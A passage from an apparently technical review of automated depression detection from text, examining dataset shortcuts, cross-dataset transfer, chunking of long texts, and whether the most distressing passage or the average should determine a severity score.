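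Training only on the participant's words removes Ellie's prompts, but an answer such as "I haven't gone to therapy since I was a teenager" still reveals what Ellie asked.

### Labels from forums and self-disclosure

Some social media researchers label a post by the forum it appeared in, so everything in Reddit's r/depression counts as depressed. Others search for users who disclose a diagnosis and collect everything they have posted. The Reddit Self-reported Depression Diagnosis dataset (RSDD) takes the second approach, comparing 9,921 users who disclosed a diagnosis with 107,316 similarly active users of forums unrelated to mental health, according to *AI Models for Depressive Disorder Detection and Diagnosis* (2025).

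*Measuring Mental Health Variables in Computational Research* (2025) counts labels based on depression forum posts and labels based on disclosed diagnoses among methods with poor or unknown validity. Some people post in a depression forum about a partner, or to encourage others after recovering. A disclosed diagnosis may be accurate but still be weak evidence about any particular post. *Then and Now* (2022) points out that a single statement becomes the label for writing from a long and variable period.

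The choice of comparison group causes a separate problem. *Decoding Linguistic Nuances in Mental Health Text Classification Using Expressive Narrative Stories* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared posts from r/AnxietyDepression with posts from forums about cooking and healthy eating. BERT and naive Bayes, a much simpler method that here only counted words, both classified 99% of the test posts correctly. Shuffling the sentences within a post made no discernible difference to the neural models.

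The 99% measures how well a program can tell posts on a mental health forum from posts on a food forum. The program would probably label a cheerful post about antidepressants as depressed, and a post about braising steak as not depressed even if its writer was in despair. The data preparation may have added another shortcut. Tang and colleagues removed posts without a first-person pronoun from the depression posts but, by their description, not from the food posts, so any post without a word like "I" or "my" had to be about food.

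The researchers knew that an irrelevant comparison group gives misleading results, and also compared the depression posts with personal stories from forums such as r/relationship and r/AmItheAsshole. Against these more personal and emotional posts, BERT's accuracy fell to 96%, a roughly fourfold rise in its error rate, and that of naive Bayes fell to 93%. Even this comparison partly tests topic, because people use different words to describe a quarrel with a boyfriend and a struggle with anxiety.

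*Cognitive-Linguistic Indicators of Depression in Online Communities* presents a similar result as depression detection. It reports an F1 of 0.94 using 1,937 Reddit posts from a public collection on suicide and depression. The words that a simpler baseline model associated most strongly with depression included "suicide", "kill" and "anymore". Post length may also have helped the system, which received each post's word count as a feature. About 12% of the depression posts were too long for the language model to process in full, compared with 4% of the control posts. If people write longer posts in a support forum than elsewhere, a model can use that difference without detecting any symptom.

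High scores can't validate a dataset until someone has ruled out easy shortcuts, because a dataset with such a shortcut would also produce high scores. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (Hasan and Saquer, 2026) reports human checks of its labels, but also cites F1 scores of 93% to 99% as further validation of its datasets.

A more similar comparison group helps, but it can introduce a new shortcut. For a 2025 competition on detecting depression from online text, *SINAI at eRisk@CLEF 2025* (2025) compared posts from r/depression with posts from r/AdviceForTeens and posts from across Reddit that contained words such as "sad" or "friendship". It also deleted the forums' names from the text. These control posts are much closer in mood to depression posts than recipes are, but a model could do well by recognizing teenagers' writing.

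Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, used models to identify which of four forums a post came from. All four forums were about mental illness or suicide, but many posts still named their own forum's topic. In the anxiety forum, 69.3% of posts contained "anxiety" or a variant, and in the depression forum, 39.8% named depression. Huynh and Pham deleted the names of all four conditions from the test posts and measured how much worse the models became at identifying anxiety posts.

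Every model tested this way lost accuracy. GPT-5.6-luna, a commercial model prompted without training, fell from an F1 of 0.806 to 0.720. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model fine-tuned on posts from these forums, fell from 0.812 to 0.559. It then found only 42% of the anxiety posts and labelled too many posts as depression, the most common category. Fine-tuning may have made it more reliant on the deleted word, although the two models also differ in size and design. Part of each drop may come from the damage that deletion does to a sentence. The drop also doesn't show that relying on the word is always a mistake, since "I have anxiety" is legitimate evidence when the task is to detect anxiety. This reliance matters most for people who haven't yet named their condition, whom an early-warning tool would most need to find.

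How training data is labelled may also determine which features help a model. In *The Divergence Hypothesis*, Hassan (2026) tested this for stress detection on two sets of tweets, one labelled by human readers and the other labelled automatically by whether the author had disclosed a diagnosis. Hassan then added short strings of letters from the text, which capture particular words, to a model of writing style. F1 fell from 0.701 to 0.617 on the human-labelled tweets and rose from 0.504 to 0.567 on the automatically labelled ones. This fits the idea that automatic labels reward particular words, but stress keywords had already been removed from the human-labelled tweets, which would make word features less useful there however the tweets were labelled.

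### Moving models between datasets

A model that relies on a pattern peculiar to one dataset should do worse on another dataset that lacks it. *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze, 2020) found that models performed substantially worse when moved between platforms. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires* (Nguyen, Yates and colleagues, 2022) tested whether limiting what a model can use would reduce such losses.

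They used three Reddit datasets. RSDD and eRisk2018 rely on self-disclosed diagnoses, and RSDD also leaves out posts from mental health forums. The third, TRT, takes its depressed users from r/depression and its controls from r/AskReddit, a general question-and-answer forum. Nguyen and colleagues compared an ordinary BERT model, free to use anything in the text, with a constrained model that works in two steps:

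1. Nine classifiers, one for each PHQ-9 item, score every post for signs of a symptom. They learn from posts that match phrases such as "can't sleep", after rules have filtered out many negations and mentions of other people.
2. A second model decides whether the user is depressed from those nine scores per post, without access to the text. The symptom classifiers stay fixed while it trains, so they can't drift into detecting something else.

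The table gives the F1 for depressed users.

| Trained on | Model | Tested on TRT | Tested on RSDD | Tested on eRisk2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRT | BERT | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| TRT | Nine symptom scores | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| RSDD | BERT | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| RSDD | Nine symptom scores | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| eRisk2018 | BERT | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| eRisk2018 | Nine symptom scores | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.54 |

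BERT was the better model when tested on the same dataset it was trained on. Its advantage disappeared or reversed when it was tested on a different dataset, most sharply after training on TRT, where the forum itself had supplied the label. After training on RSDD, BERT's performance dropped much less, and restricting it to symptom scores brought no improvement. This would be expected if leaving the mental health forums out of RSDD had removed an easy shortcut. A variant that passed on more detail from each symptom classifier had a higher F1 than BERT in five of the six transfers between datasets and tied in the other.

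Nguyen and colleagues also added a tenth "symptom" whose definition was learned during training. This raised the F1 on TRT from 0.64 to 0.79, but the same TRT-trained model's F1 on RSDD fell from 0.35 to 0.21, about as low as BERT's. The added symptom had evidently captured something that was useful in TRT but misleading in RSDD.

Shortcuts explain only part of BERT's collapse. F1 depends on the cutoff above which a model classifies someone as depressed, and a cutoff that suits one dataset may be wrong for another. The AUC does not depend on the cutoff, and on eRisk2018 it was 0.84 for the TRT-trained BERT and 0.85 for the constrained model. BERT was still ranking those users well, so a new cutoff would probably have recovered much of the loss. On RSDD, the AUC was 0.66 for BERT and 0.78 for the constrained model, a difference that no change of cutoff could remove. Even so, the constrained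 model's F1 on RSDD was only 0.35, the same as Nguyen and colleagues got by counting matches to their symptom phrases.

*Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing* (Pall and Yadav, 2026) reports an even steeper fall, but the result is harder to interpret. Pall and Yadav trained models to sort posts into normal, depression, anxiety and stress. Three models had an AUC of about 0.98 on held-out posts from the same collection, but only 0.64 to 0.69 on Reddit comments and 0.60 to 0.61 on tweets. The new texts had no mental health labels, so Pall and Yadav converted emotion labels, counting sadness as depression and anger as stress. A model that correctly did not classify a single sad sentence as depression would therefore be scored as wrong. The new texts were also much shorter, with Reddit comments averaging 13.5 words compared with 118 in the original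 collection. Because the labels, length and platform all changed at once, the drop doesn't show how much the models had relied on shortcuts.

Some models transfer better. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) trained models on texts written by a language model and tested them on transcripts of human speech. The predicted depression scores still separated a clinical group from controls, with an AUC of 0.695 for a model based on the PHQ-9 questionnaire and 0.780 for one based on the DASS-21. *Foundation Model-based Evaluation of Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (2025) found that models trained on English-language collections, including DAIC-WOZ, mostly kept F1 scores above 70% to 80% on other collections. These results are not directly comparable with Nguyen's because the models also used sound, the results cover dementia as well as depression, and the F1 scores give more weight to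 the larger group.

Two datasets with different names may also contain the same texts. *Structure vs. Chain-of-Thought* (2026) compared DepSeverity, a collection of Reddit posts graded for depression severity, with Dreaddit, an older collection on stress. All 3,530 distinct DepSeverity posts appear word for word in Dreaddit, and none comes from a depression forum. A model trained on Dreaddit and tested on DepSeverity would therefore be tested on posts from its training data, labeled for depression severity instead of stress.

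## Splitting long writing into chunks

Most tweets and forum posts are short enough for a model to process whole, but many diaries, essays and interviews are not. RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, can process at most 512 tokens at once, or roughly 380 English words, because it represents each token's position by a learned list of numbers and has these lists for only 512 positions. A 5,120-token essay, about 3,800 words, is ten times the limit.

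### Truncation, fixed chunks and overlapping windows

Truncation keeps the first 512 tokens and discards the rest, which is 90% of this essay. The beginning isn't always the most informative part. *Optimizing Speech-Input Length for Speaker-Independent Depression Classification* (Rutowski, Harati and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts of people answering an app's questions about topics such as work and home life. In answers of 150 to 200 words, the first 60% of the words predicted depression less well than the rest, by 6% on the AUC scale.

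Discarding the end of a text does not always make predictions worse. *EmoTrack* (Wu, Li and He, 2026) kept only the participant's first 80 turns in each DAIC-WOZ interview, and its average error was 4.6% lower than with 384 turns, or about 0.12 points on the PHQ-8. The error's standard deviation across training runs was larger (0.39), so the improvement may be due to chance.

Splitting a text into fixed-size chunks keeps all of it. If each chunk holds *K* tokens, chunk *i* runs from token (*i* − 1)*K* + 1 to token *iK*, so an essay of 5,120 tokens becomes ten chunks of 512. A cut can fall mid-sentence, so one chunk may end with "I never" and the next begin with "think about dying". *Recursive chunking*, which *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes, avoids most of these cuts. It splits the text between paragraphs first, then between sentences, and between words only if a piece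 is still too long.

Overlapping windows move forward by less than their own length. For a text of *L* tokens, a window of *W* tokens and a step of *s* tokens, the number of chunks is

*n* = (*L* − *W*) / *s* + 1,

with the fraction rounded up. With 512-token windows moved 256 tokens at a time, the essay gives (5,120 − 512) / 256 + 1 = 19 chunks. Zhao (2025), in *Human Empathy as Encoder*, uses these settings in HEAE, a system that grades depression severity from a student's narrative together with a teacher's ratings.

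With overlapping windows, any passage of up to 256 tokens lies whole inside at least one window, but the model has almost twice as much text to process. Every token appears in two windows except the first 256 and the last 256, which appear in one. Averaging the windows therefore gives the opening and the ending half as much weight as the rest, even though the ending of a diary is its most recent part.

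### What cutting loses

Suppose a program cuts this invented diary into four chunks:

1. "2 March. Awake at four. Spent the evening copying out Dad's letters from 1987, the winter he lost his job."
2. "'I can't see the point of getting up. Nobody would notice if I didn't.'"
3. "9 March. Awake at four again. Told Priya I wanted to disappear."
4. "16 March. Reread last week's entry and laughed. I wanted to disappear from her wedding planning, nothing more. Still waking at four."

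Read alone, chunk 2 looks like the diarist's own despair, because only chunk 1 shows that the father wrote these words in 1987. An overlapping window could keep these two chunks together, but it would not help with chunks 3 and 4 in a real diary, where thousands of tokens might separate an alarming statement from its retraction a week later.

Splitting the text affects the early waking differently, by hiding how long it has lasted. Three chunks mention it, but each contains at most one dated night and a vague "again" or "still". Together, they suggest a two-week problem, which a high score on the PHQ-9 sleep item requires.

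Combining chunks by averaging, or by any other rule that ignores their sequence, also loses the order of events. A diary that moves from despair to relief then gets the same score as one with the same chunks in reverse. Developers can give the model each chunk's position, but Zhao found that this significantly reduced HEAE's accuracy. Order may still matter for depression, since HEAE's labels are grades for whole narratives and may depend little on how each one unfolds.

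### One label for many chunks

Suppose the essay's writer has a PHQ-9 total of 17. This score labels the essay as a whole, so its 19 chunks have no labels of their own. The easiest solution is to copy the 17 to every chunk, but then the model learns to associate even a chunk about bus timetables with moderately severe depression. If only four chunks contain any sign of depression, the other 15 are misleading training examples. Copying a low total causes the opposite error. If the diarist above scores 2, the model learns to associate "I can't see the point of getting up" with good health.

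In a study by Rutowski and colleagues, each person answered four to six questions and then filled in the PHQ-8. The researchers labelled every answer with that person's total score, whatever the answer was about. Their models did worse on single answers than on whole sessions. The copied labels are probably only part of the reason, because single answers also contain less text.

Overlapping windows add a risk of leakage between training and test data, because neighbouring chunks share half their text. Developers therefore need to keep all of a writer's chunks in the same set, as Rutowski and colleagues did with their speakers.

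One alternative to copying labels is to combine the chunks first and compare only the combined result with the document's label. The model then never learns from a false chunk label, but it also gets no information about which chunk mattered and may learn a shortcut.

Another approach is to label each chunk for what it contains. *WPG-MoE* (2026), a system for social media, has a large language model rate every post from 0 to 3 on each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. The instructions tell the model to rate the strength of the evidence in the text, not how many days out of fourteen the symptom occurred, and to treat a lack of evidence as missing information, not a sign of health. A chunk about a bus timetable would get nine zeros, each meaning "unknown".

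### Pooling rules

A pooling rule combines the results for a document's chunks into one result. Chunk *i* has the embedding *hᵢ* and the score *sᵢ* = *hᵢW* + *b*. For example, if the final layer multiplies both numbers in an embedding by 10 and adds them, with *b* = 0, then two chunks with the embeddings (0.2, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1) score 11 and 9.

| Rule | Formula for the document score *S* | Result in the example |
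|---|---|---|
| Mean of scores | *S* = (*s₁* + … + *sₙ*) / *n* | 10 |
| Maximum of scores | *S* = max(*s₁*, …, *sₙ*) | 11 |
| Element-wise maximum of embeddings | *H* takes the largest value at each position across all chunks; *S* = *HW* + *b* | *H* = (0.8, 0.9), *S* = 17 |
| Attention weighting | *H* = *a₁h₁* + … + *aₙhₙ*; *S* = *HW* + *b* | *H* = (0.35, 0.70), *S* = 10.5 |

In attention weighting, the model computes a relevance value *rᵢ* from each chunk's embedding and converts these values into weights that add up to 1: *aᵢ* = exp(*rᵢ*) / (exp(*r₁*) + … + exp(*rₙ*)). In the example, the assumed relevance values of 1.1 and 0 give weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

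The maximum of scores selects a real passage, which a person can go back and read. The element-wise maximum takes 0.8 from one chunk and 0.9 from the other, and the resulting embedding, (0.8, 0.9), matches neither. This embedding scores 17, in the moderately severe band, although neither chunk scored above 11. The element-wise maximum could be useful if one chunk described sleeplessness and the other hopelessness, because the writer has both, but it does not identify the worst passage.

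The element-wise maximum can even hide the worst passage. Suppose a high second number indicates wellbeing, so the final layer multiplies the first number by 10 and the second by −10, then adds 10. The chunks now score 3 and 17, but their element-wise maximum scores only 9, because it combines the distress in one chunk with the wellbeing in the other. HEAE pools its chunk embeddings by taking their maximum, which Zhao says captures "peak emotional signals". But each position in the embedding has its own peak, and these peaks may come from different parts of the narrative.

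Models usually learn attention weights, but developers can also set them by hand. In *DS@GT at eRisk 2025*, Miyaguchi, Guecha and colleagues (2025) weighted each Reddit user's posts by recency, from 0.1 for the oldest to 1.0 for the newest. They multiplied this weight by a content weight, based on five of the 768 numbers in each post's embedding, and rescaled the products to add up to 1. The system caught every depressed user, but only 11% of the users it flagged were depressed. That is about the same as the share of depressed users in the whole dataset, so it was probably flagging nearly everyone. The team's other entry had the same results without attention, so attention was probably not the cause.

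Pooling also takes place inside each chunk, to combine many token embeddings into one chunk embedding. *POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 ways of doing this, mostly on passages of 300 to 500 tokens. All of them recognized passages about depression with an AUC above 0.90. This was an easy test because the comparison passages came from different kinds of source. It also did not involve grading severity.

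### How much text a score needs

Cutting a text into smaller pieces makes it easier to locate a symptom but leaves less evidence in each piece. In Rutowski and colleagues' data, the AUC fell sharply when a model was given fewer than 30 to 50 words. It levelled off at about 250 words for a single answer and about 1,000 words for a whole session. For the same total length, several answers on different topics worked better than one or two long ones. The better of their two models levelled off at a greater length, so current language models, which are newer than both, may benefit from longer texts.

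Very short chunks are a particular problem when every chunk counts equally. Splitting a 530-token essay into 512-token chunks leaves a final chunk of 18 tokens, too few for a reliable score. Under the mean rule, that chunk counts as much as the first 512 tokens, and under the maximum rule it can determine the result by itself.

Splitting can still make a score more reliable. In *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026) used existing written answers from 145 people who had been asked whether they had been depressed over the last two weeks. They scored each answer by where its embedding fell on a line between statements such as "I felt depressed" and "I felt happy". To measure reliability, they scored the odd and even sentences of each answer separately and checked how closely the two scores agreed.

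For paragraph-length answers, reliability was 0.55 when the text was embedded as one piece and 0.74 when the scores of its sentences were averaged. The correlation with PHQ-9 totals, corrected for measurement error in the questionnaire, rose from 0.59 to 0.76. However, the question had already set the topic, the person and the period, so a sentence from one of these answers loses less context than a sentence from a diary.

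### Models that read the whole text

Newer language models can process far more than 512 tokens at once. Tieleman, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue*, trained Qwen 3.5 27B to predict PHQ-9 totals from people's first week of conversation with Ash, an AI mental health app. The model accepts up to 16,384 tokens, more than three times the length of the 5,120-token essay. Each person has one text and one label, so the team didn't have to label individual chunks or choose a rule for pooling them. For 422 people held out for testing, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the actual totals and were off by 3.98 points on average.

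When a person had exchanged more than 300 messages, the team kept 300 at even intervals. Unlike truncation, this sampling covers the whole week, but it can still remove the message that explains or retracts another. The label also still covers a different period from the text, because people filled in the PHQ-9 before their first conversation.

A model that accepts a long text may still use some parts of it better than others. In a common pattern called "lost in the middle", models make better use of information near the beginning or end. *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (Basu, 2026) reports this pattern for patient records, which can exceed 100,000 tokens. *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* (2025) reports it for texts that filled up to about half of a model's input limit. Closer to the limit, models did better with information near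 the end. A diary's length and the choice of model may therefore affect which parts get the most weight.

Esmi, Nezhad-Moghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-5 vs Other LLMs in Long Short-Context Performance*, found almost no such pattern in most of the models they tested, all now superseded. They put thousands of tweets, half labelled depressed, into one prompt and asked for the numbers of the depressed ones. Accuracy declined above 5,000 tweets (70,000 tokens), reaching 50–53% at 20,000 tweets (300,000 tokens), about what guessing would achieve. About 95% of the tweets GPT-5 flagged were labelled depressed, but together with the low accuracy this implies that it found at most about 6% of the depressed tweets. The full set also exceeded the limits the paper gives for GPT-4 and Grok-4. Sorting thousands of unrelated tweets is a different task from following one person's diary, so these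 results only suggest caution with very long inputs.

Long input can lower a model's accuracy even when the model can retrieve all the relevant information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted irrelevant text into exam questions until they were 30,000 tokens long. Llama 3.1 8B could still repeat the relevant information word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases, but its accuracy fell by 24.2%. The effect varied greatly between models. Inserting 30,000 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's score on the same kind of question by one percentage point and Claude 3.5's by about 68 points.

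*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) gave language models between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens of a person's past activity and found that longer histories did not consistently improve the models' predictions of what the person would do.

*LongCounsel-8* (Li, He and Wu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on depression. It tested several methods on synthetic counselling dialogues in which each simulated client had five sessions, each with a preset PHQ-8 total. For Lee and colleagues' 23-question procedure, adding the transcripts of earlier sessions barely changed the average error for the current session (3.22 points without them, 3.25 with them), but made the method much worse at detecting improvement. When a client had improved by five points or more, it detected the improvement 77.6% of the time from the current session alone and 58.7% of the time with the earlier ones.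 These improvements averaged about seven points, of which its estimates captured 2.3 without the earlier sessions and 0.4 with them. Adding the earlier sessions made it miss only slightly more cases of worsening.

The input was only about 4,000 words across five sessions. Li and colleagues suggest that symptoms from earlier sessions kept the score high after the client had recovered. A model that reads a whole diary at once could make the same mistake, counting a bad month in spring towards a score meant to cover the last two weeks.

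## When the strongest passage decides the score

Under the maximum rule, a whole diary gets the score of the chunk with the strongest sign of distress (the peak signal). Many people would read a diary this way, since one page of despair seems more telling than forty pages about work and the weather. The rule works better for spotting danger than for grading severity.

### The argument for the peak

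The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Depressed people write mostly about other things, so signs of distress are sparse.
2. Averaging dilutes sparse signs.
3. The strongest passage is therefore the best evidence of how depressed the writer is.

The first premise holds for much everyday writing. Tieleman and colleagues note that the texts in earlier studies often contain little explicit discussion of symptoms. *Measuring Adolescents' Well-being* (2020) compared students' social media posts with their questionnaire answers. Among students with moderately severe or severe depression, only 22% of posts were strongly negative, though this was higher than the 8.6% among those with mild or moderate symptoms and the 2% among those with none.

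For *CNSocialDepress* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025), psychology experts marked depression-related phrases in posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network. They marked 9,123 phrases in 20,360 posts by 116 depressed users, fewer than one for every two posts. Phrases about worthlessness, guilt or suicide appeared about once in ten posts.

Averaging chunk scores dilutes a single strong passage, and the effect grows with the length of the text. If one of *n* chunks scores 0.9 and the rest score 0.1, the mean is 0.1 + 0.8/*n*. That is 0.26 for 5 chunks but only 0.116 for 50, barely above the 0.1 expected for a diary with no distress in it.

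But these premises alone don't justify the maximum rule. They imply that a chunk about bus timetables shouldn't lower the score, because it isn't evidence about the writer's mood, but not that the second and third most distressing chunks should be ignored. If 4 of 50 chunks describe hopelessness, a program could ignore the other 46 and use all four. The maximum rule is justified only if the weaker signs add no information once the strongest is known.

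There is some evidence that passages other than the strongest add information. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) measured how well a model could rank users by how soon they would seek help. Its concordance index, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking, rose from 0.677 with each user's ten latest posts to 0.763 with the full history. However, the number of posts was itself a strong predictor, and a longer history is also more likely to contain a higher-scoring passage. Zhao's choice of max pooling for HEAE doesn't settle the question either, because an element-wise maximum doesn't select a single passage.

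### Suicide risk

The argument is strongest for suicide risk. Someone who writes "I've finished the letters and I'll do it on Sunday" needs attention, even if the rest of a long text is about gardening.

In *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018) asked clinicians to rate the suicide risk of people who had posted in SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum, from none to severe. They divided each person's SuicideWatch posts into units of up to five posts and gave the person the highest rating of any unit. They also told raters never to downgrade, so if someone wrote "I'm going to kill myself" and later wrote that they had decided against it, the rating stayed severe.

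There are good reasons to let the strongest passage decide the score. Morgan (2021), in *Predicting short-term suicide risk*, stresses that suicidal intent varies markedly in severity over short periods, so a calm passage is weak evidence that the danger has passed. Missing a person in danger is also far worse than having someone read a harmless diary. Clinical researchers already consider a patient's worst point. *Comfort from suicidal cognition in recurrently depressed patients*, for example, treats the severity of a person's worst-ever suicidal thoughts as a known predictor of later ones.

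Shing's labels can't show that the peak predicts suicide attempts, because the researchers imposed the rule and didn't follow up the people who posted. The labels may also reflect how much each person wrote. People the experts judged to be at no risk averaged 1.08 posts in the forum, compared with 2.05 for those at severe risk. People in danger may well post more, but if raters never lower a rating, each extra post can only raise it or leave it unchanged, which could account for part of the difference.

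The maximum rule also depends heavily on how well the program interprets each passage. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) uses a language model to rate each post on eight aspects of suicide risk, including how imminent the danger is, whether the post concerns someone else, and what protects the person. A score based only on alarming language would miss these distinctions. Even when the program scores every passage accurately, the maximum leaves out protective factors that the writer mentions elsewhere.

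Suicide risk is also a poor model for overall depression severity, because thoughts of death or suicide contribute at most 3 of the PHQ-9's 27 points. A suicidal statement may be the most urgent sentence in a diary and still be weak evidence of the writer's total score.

### How often, as well as how bad

Suppose diary A has one chunk that scores 0.9 and nine that score 0.1, while all ten chunks of diary B score 0.5. Diary A ranks higher if we score each diary by its maximum (0.9 against 0.5), but B ranks higher if we use the mean (0.5 against 0.18).

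B should usually rank higher on a scale that counts days. Suppose each chunk covers one day and its score is the probability that the writer had symptoms that day. The scores then add up to the expected number of days with symptoms, which is 1.8 for A and 5 for B. If the scores measure intensity instead, A describes one terrible day and B describes ten moderately bad ones. The PHQ-9 would still rank B higher if 0.5 is bad enough for the writer to count the day.

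Xu's data also suggest that the amount of distress matters. The experts marked about 79 phrases per depressed user and about 10 per non-depressed user, so a rule that looked for any depression-related phrase would flag the average member of both groups. But Xu and colleagues did not grade how strong each phrase was, so the strongest phrases might still separate the groups.

Defenders of peak scoring can reply that the PHQ-9 total reflects how a person remembers the past two weeks, and memory gives extra weight to the worst moments. *Peak-end bias in retrospective recall of depressive symptoms on the PHQ-9* (2023) tested this with 4,322 medical interns who reported their mood daily for two weeks. The average of their lowest and most recent mood scores correlated more strongly with the PHQ-9 than the average of all their scores did. The reported bias was modest, and because the study combined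 the lowest score with the most recent one, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the peak.

In *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect for general well-being in 1,889 people, who rated how they felt several times a day for four weeks. Peaks and recent experiences influenced how people later remembered their well-being, even after accounting for their average rating. The size of the effect depended on how the question was worded, and extreme weeks had more influence than extreme moments. If the same is true of depression, a program built to predict a questionnaire total should look for the worst stretch of a diary instead of its worst sentence.

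Memory may also make people undercount their bad days. *Identifying Symptom Dynamics and Profiles of Subgroups at Risk for Major Depression* found that Korean adults reported fewer days with symptoms in retrospect than they had recorded day by day. The maximum rule could therefore predict PHQ-9 totals fairly well partly because it has the same bias as people's answers, which would not make it a better measure of how they had felt.

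### Longer texts get higher maximums

Suppose a model wrongly flags 2% of the chunks written by people who are not depressed. Such errors are easy to make. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) gives an example in which a language model mistook "they get really violent" for a sign of the writer's own agitation, when the writer was describing children at a clinic.

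If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a text of *n* chunks is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

where *p* is the false-alarm rate per chunk. With *p* = 0.02, this is about 10% for 5 chunks, 18% for 10 and 64% for 50. The longer diary is more likely to set off an alarm even though its writer is no more depressed. Extra ordinary chunks don't make it any easier to detect a real suicidal statement elsewhere in the diary.

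Errors are independent when an error in one chunk doesn't change the chance of an error in another. Overlapping windows don't meet this condition, because one misread sentence can trigger an alarm in two of them. For the 5,120-token essay with 19 overlapping windows, the formula gives 32%, which is too high if errors in neighbouring windows tend to occur together. The true chance is still at least 18% if errors are independent across the ten separate chunks, because those chunks are among the 19 windows.

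False alarms may also be concentrated among certain writers, such as those who joke about death or copy out other people's letters. Suppose one healthy writer in ten triggers false alarms in 20% of chunks and the others never do. The overall rate per chunk is still 2%, but the share of healthy writers flagged is about 7% with 5 chunks and 10% with 50. Length then matters much less on average, but the same few writers get flagged nearly every time they submit a long text. Developers should therefore measure false alarms on whole documents of different lengths, since the rate per chunk can be the same whether errors are spread evenly or concentrated among a few writers.

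Length inflates severity scores in the same way. Suppose chunk scores scatter around a writer's true PHQ-9 total in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 5 independent scores will be about 3.5 points too high on average, and the highest of 50 about 6.7 points too high. Two equally depressed people could therefore score about three points apart because one wrote more.

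A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real distress. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% for a text of 50 independent chunks, the false-alarm rate per chunk would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%. For a text of 5 chunks, a rate of 1% would be enough, so a single threshold can't hold both texts to 5%.

Scoring people by their highest-scoring post can also distort comparisons between groups that post different amounts. *LMILAtt* (Yang, 2025) used WU3D, a collection of Weibo users in which non-depressed people have about 70 posts each and depressed people about 36. Under this rule, the non-depressed users would have nearly twice as many chances of an accidental high score. In a collection where depressed people post more, the same rule would look better than it is.

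### Comparing the peak with the mean

Luongo and colleagues compared the score of the most extreme sentence with the mean score of all sentences. They had 247 observations from 145 people, most of whom took part twice, two weeks apart. They compared the text scores with the PHQ-9 and the CES-D, another self-report scale, with 20 items.

They tried three versions of the line between depressed and well, and the one built from CES-D items gave the best results:

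| Score for the paragraph | Correlation with CES-D | Correlation with PHQ-9 | Split-half reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Most extreme sentence | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Mean of sentences | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

The correlations are again corrected for measurement error in the questionnaires. For both other versions of the line, the mean also had a higher correlation than the most extreme sentence. For anxiety and worry, its correlation was higher in four of six comparisons and tied in two. Still, the correlations for the mean and the most extreme sentence are much closer to each other than either is to the correlation for the whole-text score.

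A diary might favour the peak over the mean more than these texts did, because everyone here was answering a direct question about depression and wrote little ordinary material that would dilute the mean. The reliability figures also suggest that distress appeared in more than one sentence. Luongo and colleagues calculated them by comparing the most extreme of the odd-numbered sentences with the most extreme of the even-numbered ones. If each paragraph had contained a single revealing sentence, only one half would have included it, and the two halves would have agreed poorly.

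The researchers also chose the "most extreme" sentence by its distance from zero in either direction, so a very happy sentence could be chosen over a slightly less extreme sad one. For example, if positive numbers indicate well-being, and "My new job is wonderful" scores 0.6 while "I lie awake feeling hopeless" scores −0.5, the paragraph would get 0.6, a healthy score. A proper test of the peak argument would score each text by its most depressed sentence and use texts in which distress is rare.

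Luongo and colleagues also compared their method with VADER, a word-list program that adjusts for negation and emphasis. For paragraphs, their correlations were higher than VADER's by 0.22 for the CES-D and 0.28 for the PHQ-9. But they used the best of three scoring methods for their own system and only whole-text scores for VADER. The gaps imply correlations of about 0.57 and 0.48 for VADER, so when both systems use whole-text scores, the advantage shrinks to roughly 0.02 and 0.11. Most of the reported advantage came from splitting the text into sentences, which might also have helped VADER.

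*Speaker-Aware Temporal Aggregation Strategies on Segment Representations for Depression Detection* (Pattanayak, Chou and colleagues, July 2026) is a benchmark that compares more rules, but for speech. The researchers cut recordings into three-second clips and tested six ways of combining them. They paired each method with six existing speech models on two collections, one in English and one in Mandarin, which made 72 combinations. In 24 of these, the system gave every speaker the same label.

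None of the six methods used the maximum alone. The closest, statistical pooling, combined the mean with the maximum, minimum and standard deviation. Its average F1 was slightly lower than that of the plain mean on the English recordings (0.51 against 0.53) and the Mandarin recordings (0.71 against 0.75). These differences mean little, because the test sets had only 23 and 10 speakers.

The best method on the Mandarin recordings, a network that processes the clips in order, had an average F1 of 0.81. When Pattanayak and colleagues retrained it three times with one of the speech models, its F1 averaged 0.11, and in two of the runs it labelled everyone healthy. They therefore recommend no default method. Their results are a reason to distrust any pooling comparison based on a single training run, including comparisons on text.

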